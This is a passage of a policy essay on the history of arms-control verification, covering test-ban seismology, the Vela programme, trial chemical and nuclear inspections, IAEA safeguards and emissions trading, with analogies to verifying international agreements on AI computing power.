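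Scientists from both sides met again in Geneva at the end of 1959 to discuss the Hardtack data. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, used the verbatim records to reconstruct how they read the same measurements. The dispute turned on how an explosion's yield *Y*, in kilotons, relates to its seismic magnitude *M*:

- American scientists: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet scientists: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

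For one kiloton, log *Y* is zero, so the formulas give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2. Because magnitude is logarithmic, the Soviet formula predicts waves about three and a half times as large. The difference also changes how many earthquakes could hide a test. The 1958 experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now put the number at 25,000 and the Soviets at 3,000. The Soviet scientists had excluded stations between 1,100 and 2,500 km from the explosions, where waves arrive weakened, and they rejected the American seismometer because it did not match the 1958 specification.

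Barth found that the scientists' positions divided entirely by nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about a test ban. Bethe, who wanted a ban, presented the decoupling theory alongside Latter, who did not. The meeting ended without a joint conclusion, even though an expert who argues against his own political hopes ought to be unusually credible. The Bayesian reasoning about demonstrations depends on the rival accepting the test result, but in 1959 the Soviet delegation did not accept the instrument.

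The American estimates were also badly wrong. Richards and Zavales report that Romney expected 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China to be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, and that by the early 1970s seismologists knew the number was about zero.

An even closer parallel to the proof-of-concept argument comes from March 1960, when Soviet engineers fired 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia. The Soviet side reported seismic waves as strong as those from five kilotons under Rainier's conditions. If so, explosions in parts of the Soviet Union were much easier to detect than explosions in Nevada. Latter refused to accept the report because it came without "any confirmatory details". Richards and Zavales think the report was about right. A state had run a demonstration on its own territory and reported an important result that was probably correct, but it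 failed to convince a leading expert on the other side because he could not check the data.

That result would have mattered within weeks, because the United States had just proposed to ban only underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which American experts took to be about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold on condition that smaller tests stopped too. Later measurements put magnitude 4.75 at about ten kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 kilotons at the main Soviet test site. The Americans had calibrated the limit at home, and it would have allowed the United States to test explosions about four times as powerful as those allowed to the Soviet Union.

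### What Vela changed

In March 1959 an American panel under Lloyd Berkner recommended a large programme of research on detecting nuclear tests. According to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), the Defense Department started it on 2 September that year. The department's Advanced Research Projects Agency ran it under the name Vela. American seismology had received about $0.7 million a year in national support before 1960. The panel asked for $18 million a year for better instruments and research, plus $12 million in each of two years for experimental explosions. The government spent about what the panel had recommended for seismology.

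Vela's seismic part set up a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations, most of them outside the United States. It also tested seismometers in deep boreholes, which made signals five to ten times clearer against background noise. In October 1961 six of the new stations recorded the first Soviet underground test. When the Soviet Union tested underground again on 2 February 1962, the Atomic Energy Commission announced it the same day.

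Some results were discouraging. In December 1961 the United States exploded a three-kiloton device called Gnome 350 metres underground in New Mexico. Seismologists calculated a depth of about 130 km, which would have marked it as an earthquake. Their estimate of its location was also so far off that inspectors, limited to 200 square kilometres under the Soviet proposal, would have searched the wrong area.

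Greater sensitivity also meant more earthquakes to explain. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1962) gives the conclusions of an American and British technical meeting that March. Western systems outside the Soviet Union could detect about 125 shallow events a year there, while the network proposed at Geneva would detect about 1,000. By July, though, researchers had found that the old earthquake estimates, which extrapolated from records of 1932 and 1936, were far too high. The Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, compared with the old estimate of 100. Only ten to 15 of them would remain unidentified, so Washington could ask for fewer inspections. In this case, national research changed the negotiating position of the government that had paid for it.

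The Soviet Union had less to learn from this research because it had said since 1958 that detection was good enough to verify a ban. In 1962 it argued that each side's own instruments would suffice without inspectors. American successes in detection strengthened that argument.

The Vela satellites were launched too late to demonstrate detection before the treaty. The Atomic Energy Commission flew experimental detectors on other spacecraft in 1961 and 1962, according to a U.S. Space Force history, but the first pair of Vela satellites went up on 16 October 1963, six days after the Limited Test Ban Treaty entered into force. In August 1962 a Pentagon panel had rated tests in outer space as difficult to detect, so the United States gave up such tests before it had satellites in orbit to watch for them. According to Sandia Lab News' *Happy 60th birthday to Vela, watchman for nuclear detonations*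 (2023), the satellites could not observe the Earth's atmosphere until the fourth pair, in April 1967. Anyone who cites Vela as a model for research on AI verification can therefore say that the programme began before the treaty, but not that it had working satellites by then.

Vela also differs from a compute register because it was designed to detect other countries' tests. It gave Moscow no information about whether the United States would keep a ban. Vela's closest counterpart in AI policy is IFP's recommendation that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power unilaterally.

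### Three inspections or seven

By early 1963 the dispute over a comprehensive ban had narrowed to a few inspections a year on Soviet territory.

| Date | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| February–March 1960 | about 20 | no quota |
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | fewer than the earlier 12 to 20 | none |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 3 at most |

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five inspections. A misunderstanding made the bargaining worse. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Soviet officials believed after two informal conversations in late 1962, held without an interpreter, that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four inspections. Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten.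 In December Khrushchev wrote to accept the supposed offer, but Kennedy said that nobody had made it.

Seven inspections a year instead of three would have made cheating noticeably riskier. Suppose that 12 earthquakes a year look suspicious, that Moscow adds one secret test, and that inspectors choose at random among the 13 events. They have a 23% chance of inspecting the test with three inspections and a 54% chance with seven. If Moscow carries out three secret tests in the year, the chance of inspecting at least one of them is 52% with three inspections and 88% with seven. But Kennedy could not learn from seismology whether a 52% risk would be enough to deter Khrushchev.

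It also could not remove Khrushchev's objection to inspectors, who, he wrote in his memoirs, "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". This trade-off, which Coe and Vaynman describe, arose even though the inspectors would have searched open country rather than the inside of weapons plants. The two governments also explored sealed automatic stations, or "black boxes", that would record earthquakes on Soviet soil without a foreign crew. In January 1963 they exchanged proposed sites and measurements of background noise. The Soviet Union would accept three stations. The United States thought that as few as seven might be enough, but it still wanted inspections as well.

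When the final talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections. The negotiators turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and signed it on 5 August. The treaty has five short articles and no provisions for verification, because both sides assumed their own instruments would be enough.

The partial ban excluded underground tests mainly because the United States would not ban them without inspections, but there were other reasons. The partial ban stopped most of the fallout, which was what the public feared, and let the weapons laboratories keep testing underground. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff made an extensive underground testing programme a condition of their support. Richards and Zavales judge that Congress would probably not have accepted a comprehensive ban even if the two leaders had agreed on the number of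 inspections.

### Trials that rivals ran together

Seismologists solved much of the identification problem soon afterwards. They found that when an underground explosion and an earthquake send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, the explosion produces much weaker waves along the surface. In Nevada the surface waves from earthquakes were, on average, more than six times as large. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the Geneva network.

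No comprehensive ban followed for almost 30 years. The 1974 threshold treaty raised a different technical problem, because monitors now had to estimate the size of an explosion. Later formulas in Richards and Zavales, which relate seismic magnitude (*M*) to yield in kilotons (*Y*), show how easily these estimates could be wrong. At the main Soviet site, *M* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*, so a permitted 150-kiloton test has a magnitude of about 6.1. Under the Nevada formula, *M* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*, the same magnitude implies roughly 470 kilotons. American analysts corrected for part of this difference, but in the 1980s the Reagan administration still accused Moscow of probably exceeding the limit. More tests in Nevada could not resolve the question because the uncertainty was about Soviet rock.

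In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near Soviet and American nuclear test sites. American seismologists began recording near Semipalatinsk that July, and stations around the Nevada site followed. The project showed that the Soviet government would allow American scientists and instruments near its main test site, which research inside the United States could not have shown. The project had less effect on American policy. Gorbachev had suspended Soviet tests in August 1985 and wanted the United States to do the same, but it continued testing.

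In 1988 the two governments carried out the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American specialists measured a Soviet explosion at Semipalatinsk and Soviet specialists measured an American one in Nevada. Each team buried a cable near the other side's device and measured how fast the shock wave crushed the cable, which gives the yield without a seismic formula. Each side could then compare that yield with the seismic signal. In June 1990 the two presidents signed a new protocol that allowed such measurements for larger tests, and the threshold treaty entered into force that December, 16 years after it was signed.

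This sequence is the best support in the test-ban record for the idea that a demonstration can make a treaty possible. The experiment addressed the exact point in dispute, each side used its own instruments on the other's territory, and the protocol adopted the method they had tried. However, the governments agreed to the experiment as part of new talks on testing that they had opened in 1987. It helped two governments that already wanted an agreement settle its terms, but it is impossible to know whether it would have persuaded a government that did not want one.

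Work on a multilateral network took longer. The Group of Scientific Experts, which brought together seismologists appointed by many governments, began meeting in Geneva in 1976. In its first large trial, in 1984, participants exchanged summary measurements such as wave arrival times. They exchanged full recordings in 1991 and began running a prototype of a permanent system in 1995. The monitoring network of the 1996 treaty grew out of that prototype. The network has 170 seismic stations, as many as the 1960 design for the Geneva network. The 50 that report continuously can detect events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America.

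Vela made American officials more confident in American instruments and paid for much of the science that the Group's later trials used. Those trials gave many governments experience with a system that their own scientists helped to run, and negotiators could write a version of it into the treaty.

### Did detection matter?

A sceptic can argue that politics settled all these outcomes and that governments used detection as an excuse. Two US Senate votes give this view some support. In September 1963 the Senate approved a treaty with no verification provisions by 80 votes to 19. On 13 October 1999 it rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which came with an international monitoring network and on-site inspections, by 51 votes to 48. The 1963 treaty, unlike the later one, let the United States keep developing weapons through underground tests. The long delay after the late 1960s also supports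 the sceptic's view, since the superpowers kept testing even though detection had met the old American standard.

The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because monitors faced a harder task than in 1963. The 1996 treaty forbids nuclear explosions of any size, including some too small for seismometers to detect. Opponents in 1999 raised this problem and also argued that the United States might one day need tests to keep its arsenal reliable. Better instruments could have answered only the first objection, and the standard for doing so was partly political. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, wrote that a monitoring network must "defeat adequately any credible attempt to evade" it, which leaves someone to decide what counts as adequate and credible.

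The sceptic's account also does not explain the terms of the agreements well. Washington cut its demand from 20 inspections to seven partly because Vela had found fewer suspicious earthquakes, and the threshold treaty came into force with a measurement method that both sides had tried. Detection research seems to have most affected what governments asked for and how they wrote the rules. Whether they wanted a ban at all depended much more on their plans for their weapons.

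The comprehensive treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. After Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, nine ratifications were missing, including those of the United States and China. India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed the treaty. The international network registered all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which had a yield below one kiloton.

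## Trial inspections at home before the chemical, nuclear and biological weapons regimes

Seismologists could study nuclear tests from abroad, but nobody can tell from there whether a chemical plant makes pesticide or nerve gas. States that wanted a ban on chemical weapons therefore had to consider opening factories and military bases to foreign inspectors. Many of them rehearsed such inspections at their own sites from the late 1980s, while still negotiating the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. These rehearsals are the closest historical match for a national AI register or licence, because governments used their own companies and armed forces to test the procedures they expected a treaty to contain.

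### Chemical plants

By 1988 the negotiators at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva had a draft, known as the rolling text, that sorted chemicals into schedules. Schedule 1 covered warfare agents, and Schedule 2 covered ingredients for them that also have civilian uses. Companies that made Schedule 2 chemicals would have to declare the quantities and accept routine inspections. Governments ran "national trial inspections" to test whether these rules would work in a real factory.

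The Conference on Disarmament (1989) published the report of a West German trial in which government experts acted as the international inspectorate. On 9 February 1989, five inspectors visited a plant that made a Schedule 2 chemical, used in medicines, pigments and corrosion inhibitors, along with about 30 other products. The plant was hard to check because the company made the chemical for only a few weeks a year, had the capacity to make ten times as much, and could switch the equipment to another product within a week.

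The inspectors had visited two weeks earlier to agree what they would see. During the inspection, they took samples and tested them for the declared chemical, then mixed the samples and looked for phosphorus, arsenic, sulphur, chlorine and aromatic compounds. The managers had said that none of the samples contained these, so a trace would have suggested a warfare agent. The inspectors also checked the declared quantities against receipts, sales lists, storage papers and weight cards, on which the company had covered the names of suppliers and customers. The company did not disclose its reaction temperatures and pressures, and its confidential papers stayed locked at the plant. The quantities matched, and the laboratories found no sign of Schedule 1 chemicals.

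The experts concluded that routine inspections were generally suitable for the task, because so many records in a large chemical company depend on one another that a manager who falsified one figure would have to falsify many. They warned that this did not hold for small firms or isolated units, and that a large complex could make the same chemical in another building. An auditor who compares a data centre's usage logs with its electricity bills and chip purchases would rely on similar reasoning. The German trial tested whether inspectors could confirm a true declaration in a day. Because nobody tried to cheat, it did not test whether they would expose a false one.

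Egypt and France also reported trials to the Conference on Disarmament. It is hard to say how much the factory trials changed the treaty. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco 1991) traces the convention's annex on confidentiality to a French proposal of 1989. One draft included a class of information that inspectors may not take away from the plant, and the German inspectors had treated the company's papers in the same way. However, the 1988 text already allowed for locking papers up on site, so the German trial seems to have confirmed that rule rather than produced it.

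### British bases and managed access

Routine inspections would cover only declared plants. To catch hidden ones, the United States had proposed in 1984 that states could demand "challenge inspections" of undeclared sites on each other's territory. The Soviet Union accepted mandatory challenge inspections in August 1987. Western governments then had to consider the consequences more carefully, since the rule would also let Soviet officials demand to see a store of British or American nuclear weapons.

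Over two years, the British government ran six practice challenge inspections at its own sites to see whether it could demonstrate compliance and still protect its secrets. The defence minister Archie Hamilton told Parliament that Britain was the first country to do practical work on the problem (Hansard, 1990). The government also wanted to influence the negotiations. The Foreign Office minister William Waldegrave said the trials would help negotiators write effective provisions (Hansard, 1989).

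Cooper (1990), who advised the British delegation in Geneva, writes in *Inspections on Request* that the early inspections went badly. Inspectors became frustrated when they had to bargain for every bit of access, and more suspicious when a building they had bargained to enter turned out to be empty. The hosts therefore devised "random selective access". At an air force station that stored nuclear weapons, they let the inspectors choose any 20% of the visible storage bunkers to enter. Staff covered sensitive features before the inspectors went in, and anyone who entered or left in the meantime had to pass a check, so that nobody could remove anything.

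At a site that designed and made parts for nuclear weapons, the hosts divided the most sensitive building into about 40 zones and let the inspectors enter up to 20% of them. Staff covered equipment there too, but only objects too small to hide anything relevant to the treaty. The inspection team included a nuclear scientist but could not work out what the building was for.

Cooper goes too far in arguing that chemical weapons were practically ruled out in every zone because the inspectors chose zones freely and the hosts could not predict their choices. If a state has hidden weapons in some of 40 zones and the inspectors choose eight at random, their chance of finding any depends heavily on how many zones contain them.

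| Zones with hidden weapons | Chance that inspectors enter at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 10 | 92% |

A state with one small store would probably escape detection, although a 20% risk of exposure might be enough to deter it. A large training run would be closer to the bottom row, because it occupies thousands of chips at once. If the run filled ten of a site's 40 computer halls, inspectors who entered eight halls would very probably enter at least one of the halls it used, but they would still have to recognise what the chips were doing.

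The British trials clearly influenced the treaty. Greco reports that by late 1991 the draft rules for challenge inspections included "managed access", which means inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. Part X of the final convention's Verification Annex allows an inspected state four practices that Cooper had described in 1990: removing papers, covering equipment, logging off computers and asking the inspectors to choose a percentage of the buildings to inspect.

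But the trials cannot have won over the Soviet Union, which had accepted challenge inspections before they began, and they were more relevant to doubters elsewhere. Greco observed in 1991 that the American administration was backing away from mandatory inspections and leaning towards a limited right of refusal, mainly because it feared leaks of security information, and that some developing countries shared this fear. The convention contains no right of refusal. A requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council members vote within 12 hours to stop it. The British method gave worried governments an alternative to refusing, though it is unclear how many it persuaded.

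Some later trials involved more than one government. CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations* lists a February 1991 report on two joint practice inspections by Britain and West Germany. In August 1990, American and Soviet negotiators reached a preliminary agreement to hold two trial challenge inspections with each other.

States can rehearse an inspection procedure and still not use it. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) names eight countries that had run trial challenge inspections, including India, Pakistan and the United States. But more than five years after the convention took effect, no state had requested a real one, even though the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations. Tucker expected governments to weigh the risks of exposing their intelligence sources and provoking a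 request in return. The trials had also used teams of about ten, but a major site might need many more inspectors. John Walker, a British official, told Tucker's workshop about one lesson that nobody could have learned from a draft text. Inspectors became suspicious when their hosts were too helpful, because they felt the hosts were leading them.

### Real and fake warheads

The British hosts could hide their nuclear weapons because the inspectors were looking for chemical ones. The United States had already attempted the harder task of proving that an object is a nuclear weapon without revealing how it works. In the 1960s it offered to transfer 60,000 kg of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful use if the Soviet Union transferred 40,000 kg, with each side dismantling nuclear weapons to supply the material. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*, the Defense Department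 and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency set up the Cloud Gap programme in 1963. The programme tested how inspectors could monitor the dismantling.

Field Test 34 (FT-34) ran from June to October 1967 at four Atomic Energy Commission plants. Inspectors examined 40 real weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes, according to the final report, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). Nearly all the inspectors were serving military officers with some background in nuclear weapons or chemistry. They worked at four levels of access, while specialists noted every classified fact each level exposed. Teams that included engineers and physicists later judged the same kinds of objects.

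| Access level | Main addition at this level | Classified items exposed | Correct calls by all inspectors | Fakes spotted by the later teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | View of the outside | 34 | 53% | 8% |
| 2 | View through access doors | 41 | 67% | 23% |
| 3 | Radiation detectors | 60 | 71% | 23% |
| 4 | X-ray plates | 112 | 80% | 58% |

Inspectors at the lowest level of access did no better than if they had called all 72 objects real, which would have been right 56% of the time. At the X-ray level they did much better, but the plant exposed more than three times as many secrets, and the later teams still accepted 42% of the fakes. Inspectors identified every object correctly only when they had essentially complete access. The table is a rare measurement of the trade-off between transparency and security, and it includes no level of access that would have both made inspectors confident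 and kept the secrets safe.

FT-34 is also unusual because the hosts tried to cheat. When the inspectors analysed uranium and plutonium in the plants' laboratories, technicians secretly substituted materials or altered the equipment in 187 of 504 operations. The inspectors detected seven of these evasions, mostly because equipment failed or laboratory staff made mistakes. In one case, inspectors overheard a technician telling a supervisor that somebody had changed part of a mass spectrometer overnight. The final team, three experienced laboratory scientists, faced 12 evasions and detected none.

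Weighing everything did not solve the problem. The largest discrepancy in a batch was 800 pounds, which was about 3% of the batch's weight but equalled 93% of the fissile material the plants recovered from a batch. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended that inspectors have complete control of the laboratory.

Some of the leaks surprised the organisers. Inspectors worked out the dimensions of the weapons' nuclear cores from empty, unclassified containers. One team collected a tiny radioactive sample from a work area that staff had already cleaned, and analysis of the sample revealed classified information. The agency concluded that a purpose-built site could protect most secrets if inspectors saw little. It also concluded that American staff should rehearse the exact procedure again before any foreigner took part.

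The US Atomic Energy Commission's internal memo *Project Cloud Gap* (1967) records that the commission's staff had doubted the value of the test from the start. They thought that only firing a weapon could prove it was real. They also pointed out that the American proposal didn't depend on such proof, because if the Soviet Union handed over the agreed quantities of uranium and plutonium, it would not matter whether the objects it destroyed had been real weapons. An AI agreement could avoid a similar difficulty by counting the chips a state takes out of use, rather than trying to establish what those chips had computed.

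The proposed transfer never became a treaty, so FT-34 had no treaty text to change. It could not have reassured Moscow either, because its report was secret. Research on the underlying problem continued. UK government (2010) describes joint work with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, on an "information barrier". This device compares a measurement with agreed criteria and shows only whether the object passes or fails.

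### American reactors and national accounts

Nuclear power stations held fewer military secrets. In 1962 the United States agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect four small reactors, and in 1964 it added Yankee, a commercial power station in Massachusetts. In December 1967 President Johnson said that once inspections began under the planned Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA could inspect all American nuclear activities except those with direct significance for national security. Britain made a similar offer two days later.

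These offers did little to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, since both countries already had them. They were aimed at industrial states that would have to give up the option of a bomb, such as West Germany, Japan and Italy. Companies there feared that inspectors would disrupt their plants and leak their designs while American competitors worked undisturbed. By accepting the same inspections, the United States could show that the burden was tolerable and that American companies would share it. The offers were thus a domestic demonstration for other countries, though mainly for allies whose doubts were commercial.

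The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty did not make the American offer binding. Article III requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons, and the American agreement with the IAEA took effect separately in 1980. West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976, but both also depended on the United States for their defence, so it is uncertain how much the offer influenced them. The Soviet Union and China opened some civilian sites to the IAEA in the 1980s.

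National registers play a larger part in this system than in any other arms-control regime. Under the IAEA's model agreement of 1971, each state without nuclear weapons has to keep a national system of accounting for its nuclear material. For each plant and period, accountants calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A positive result may mean that somebody has taken material, or it may come from measurement error. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%. It could lose 80 kg without the accountants being sure that anything was missing, and the IAEA assumes that about 8 kg is enough for a bomb. AI chips are easier to account for because officials can count them and record their serial numbers. Greco points out that nuclear accounting also has an advantage, because it covers only uranium, plutonium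 and thorium, which are radioactive and so relatively easy to detect.

Under the model agreement, IAEA inspectors check the national accounts with their own measurements, but they can inspect less where a state's system works well. A compute register could likewise reduce the work of foreign inspectors without replacing them.

Most states took on the duty to keep accounts when they joined the treaty, so their registers were not early demonstrations. Western Europe is a partial exception, because members of Euratom, the European nuclear community, had run a common system of accounts and inspections for years before 1968. They did not want the IAEA to duplicate it, and Article III accommodated Euratom by letting states conclude inspection agreements as a group. Existing infrastructure thus influenced the treaty text because its owners wanted to keep it, not because seeing it had persuaded a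 rival.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. IAEA inspectors regularly checked the material it had declared at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and reported nothing missing. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and within months they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Iraqi engineers had built a plant at Tarmiya around calutrons, machines that use powerful magnets to separate uranium isotopes. They had done some of the secret research at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the earlier inspectors had not entered.

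The earlier inspections had confirmed only that declared material was still where Iraq said it was. Greco wrote in November 1991 that the IAEA had a good record of keeping secrets, and that people now worried more about whether it could give early warning of proliferation. Greco concluded from the agency's experience that confidentiality rules can be too strict, because they can hide the information that gives outsiders confidence in a treaty.

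In 1993 the IAEA began a reform programme called "93+2", which it hoped to finish in two years. Countries including Australia, Canada and Sweden volunteered for field trials. The agency tried out broader declarations, access to more buildings, and environmental sampling. In environmental sampling, inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and laboratories check the cloth for minute particles of uranium or plutonium. These can reveal what kind of nuclear work was done in a building, even after staff have cleaned it. In 1967 the same effect had threatened the secrets of FT-34's organisers.

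The model Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in May 1997, included all three measures, with managed access to protect secrets. Inspectors may sample across wide areas only after the board has approved the method and procedures, because nobody had yet shown that such sampling was practical. This distinction closely matches what the trials had established. The IAEA, which would later run the inspections, had also taken part in the trials, so the results did not depend on one government's word.

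However, governments became willing to change the rules because of the discovery in Iraq and a dispute with North Korea over its declaration. The discovery in Iraq had persuaded them that they needed the new measures. The volunteers were not hiding weapons programmes, so their trials could show only that the measures were workable and tolerable.

### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and production of biological weapons but has no system for checking compliance. *Strengthening the BWC* (Tucker, 1998) therefore called it little more than "a gentleman's agreement". In 1994 its members created an Ad Hoc Group, which began to negotiate a protocol with declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations.

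Several states tested the idea first. Canada and the Netherlands carried out a joint trial inspection at a large vaccine plant in the early 1990s. In 1996 Australia reported on a trial at a biological production plant, and Britain and Brazil reported on a joint practice visit. The trials encouraged supporters of the protocol to think that managed access could protect commercial secrets, as it had in the chemical industry. By 1999 most of the states in the negotiations supported combining randomly selected visits, visits to clarify declarations, and voluntary visits to help states with them.

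The German chemical inspectors had relied on comparing the amount of an ingredient that entered the plant with the amount of product that left it. This method is much less useful for bacteria, because they multiply and a small undeclared culture can become a large one. A gram that doubles every half hour would reach a tonne after 20 doublings, or ten hours, if the equipment could feed it. Inspectors can therefore infer much less from a plant's purchase and stock records about how much it could have made. Trained AI models pose a similar problem, since anyone who has one can copy it.

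Commercial secrets are also harder to separate from the evidence. A drug company's most valuable secret may be a strain of microbe or the conditions in which it grows, and an inspector might carry away a few cells on a swab. The American pharmaceutical industry objected to routine visits but was more willing to accept investigations of specific suspicions. Chemical companies had also worried about secrets, but their associations supported the chemical treaty in principle and met regularly with its negotiators, as Greco notes.

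The 2001 draft tried to meet these objections by letting the host decide how much access to give during a randomly selected visit. This protected companies, but it also allowed a state with something to hide to show visitors very little. Both the trials and the objections influenced the text, and the objections weakened the inspections it proposed.

Agreement looked possible for a while. *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (Rissanen, 2001) describes a session in April and May 2001 that ended with applause and some sense of accomplishment. On 25 July the United States rejected the draft protocol and said further changes could not save it. American officials argued that the protocol would do little to catch violators while putting national security and commercial secrets at risk. The negotiations stopped without a protocol.

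Much evidence suggests that politics decided the matter. Pugwash's *Noordwijk meeting of the CBW Study Group* (1999) records that participants at a workshop that year thought some issues in the talks had become politicised though they were not technically contentious. Disarmament Diplomacy reported in 1999 that the negotiators had made significant progress on visits but still disagreed about export controls and the sharing of technology. Trial inspections at vaccine plants could not have settled those trade disputes. The US administration that took office in 2001 was also sceptical of multilateral arms control in general.

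But the American objection about detection had a technical basis, and the trials could not resolve it. Because they took place at legitimate plants with cooperative hosts, they could show that visitors learned few secrets but not how often visitors would notice a weapons programme. Supporters of the protocol could reply that routine visits were meant to make false declarations riskier, not to find weapons unaided, and that a suspicious state could then ask for an investigation. The same was true of routine inspections under the chemical treaty, which the United States had ratified in 1997. Washington therefore applied a stricter standard to biology, partly for technical reasons and partly because it wanted the agreement less.

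Trials with deliberate cheating might have addressed the point, but FT-34, which included it, had given sceptics better arguments than supporters.

Since then, some states have returned to demonstrations that need no protocol. France proposed a peer review mechanism in 2011. UNIDIR's *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives* (2024) describes such reviews, in which a government invites other members of the convention to examine parts of its national implementation, sometimes with visits to facilities. Rivals can attend if invited, but the host chooses what to show. These demonstrations have not yet produced a binding inspection system. Dando and Whitby (2025) think rapid strengthening of the convention is unlikely at present, and that when an opportunity comes, strengthening it will probably require declarations, visits and inspections like those of the chemical treaty.

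## Pollution and tax rules that began as national systems

Military secrecy complicated most of the trial inspections that preceded the arms treaties. Governments that regulate pollution or tax evasion seldom face that problem, so national systems in these fields should spread more easily if working demonstrations persuade other states. The United States built three such systems, for sulphur dioxide, foreign bank accounts and spray cans. Each influenced an international agreement, but the United States joined only one of the three.

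### Sulphur dioxide and the Kyoto Protocol

Coal-fired power stations emit sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. In 1990 Congress set a goal of cutting annual emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Acid Rain Program*. The government issues a limited number of allowances, each covering one ton, and power companies can trade them. At the end of the year, each plant needs an allowance for every ton it has emitted. Companies that can cut emissions cheaply therefore do so and sell their spare allowances to those that can't.

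This works only if officials know what each plant emits. Monitors in the chimney record the concentration of sulphur dioxide and the flow of gas every hour, and multiplying the two gives the mass emitted. If each cubic metre of gas contains 500 milligrams and two million cubic metres pass in an hour, the plant has emitted a tonne. Operators must have the monitors certified and send the data to the EPA every quarter. New plants of 25 megawatts or less can avoid continuous monitoring if they burn fuel with very little sulphur, so the expensive instruments are used mainly at the plants that emit most of the pollution.

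EPA's *2020 Power Sector Programs* (2023) reports that emissions had fallen to 778,000 tons by 2020, 95% below 1990, and that every plant in the programme complied. A plant complies by holding enough allowances to cover its metered emissions, so the compliance figure is only as reliable as the meters. EPA attributes part of the recent decline to trends in the power industry, so the record is better evidence that officials can meter large sites continuously than that trading caused the whole reduction.

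American negotiators wanted similar trading in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set limits on industrial countries' greenhouse gases. The sulphur programme had been running for almost three years by then, but the proposal still met suspicion around the world, as Brookings' *Winners and Sinners on Global Warming* recounts, and critics derided it as "selling the right to pollute". Many governments thought countries had a moral duty to cut their own pollution, and monitoring data could not answer that objection.

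Emissions trading entered the treaty largely because the United States insisted on it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change*, the US administration believed that countries could not meet the treaty's goals without effective trading. The United States also produced about a quarter of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, which gave other governments a strong reason to accommodate it.

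The American programme seems to have been more persuasive after Kyoto. European negotiators had been very hesitant about the treaty's market mechanisms, but Zapfel reports that their inclusion started a debate in Europe about a trading system of its own. The European Union launched one in 2005, four years after the United States had rejected the treaty, so American pressure cannot be the main explanation. C2ES's *The Emerging International Greenhouse Gas Market* (2002) describes the sulphur programme as one of the successful systems that shaped the new market. It gave European governments a workable design for meeting a target they had already accepted, an 8% cut from 1990 levels, after an earlier plan for a carbon tax had failed because it needed every member state's consent.

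The United States signed the protocol in 1998 but never ratified it. In July 1997, before the final negotiations, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries. In July 2001, other governments settled many of the treaty's rules in Bonn and included the kind of mechanisms the Clinton administration had wanted, but the Bush administration still refused to join. It objected to the treaty's cost and to which countries had to cut emissions, and the success of the sulphur programme had little bearing on either objection.

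### Foreign bank accounts

In 2010 Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) to find Americans who hid money abroad. Foreign banks must report their American customers' accounts to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), directly or through their own governments. The law also requires many of these customers to report their foreign assets themselves, so the IRS can compare the two reports. A foreign bank that stays outside the system, in a country with no agreement, loses 30% of certain payments from the United States, according to *Foreign Asset Reporting* (2019) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

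In 2014 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published its Common Reporting Standard, under which participating countries exchange data on accounts held by each other's residents. GAO explains that the OECD drew extensively on the intergovernmental agreements that implemented FATCA and modelled its data transmission system on the American one.

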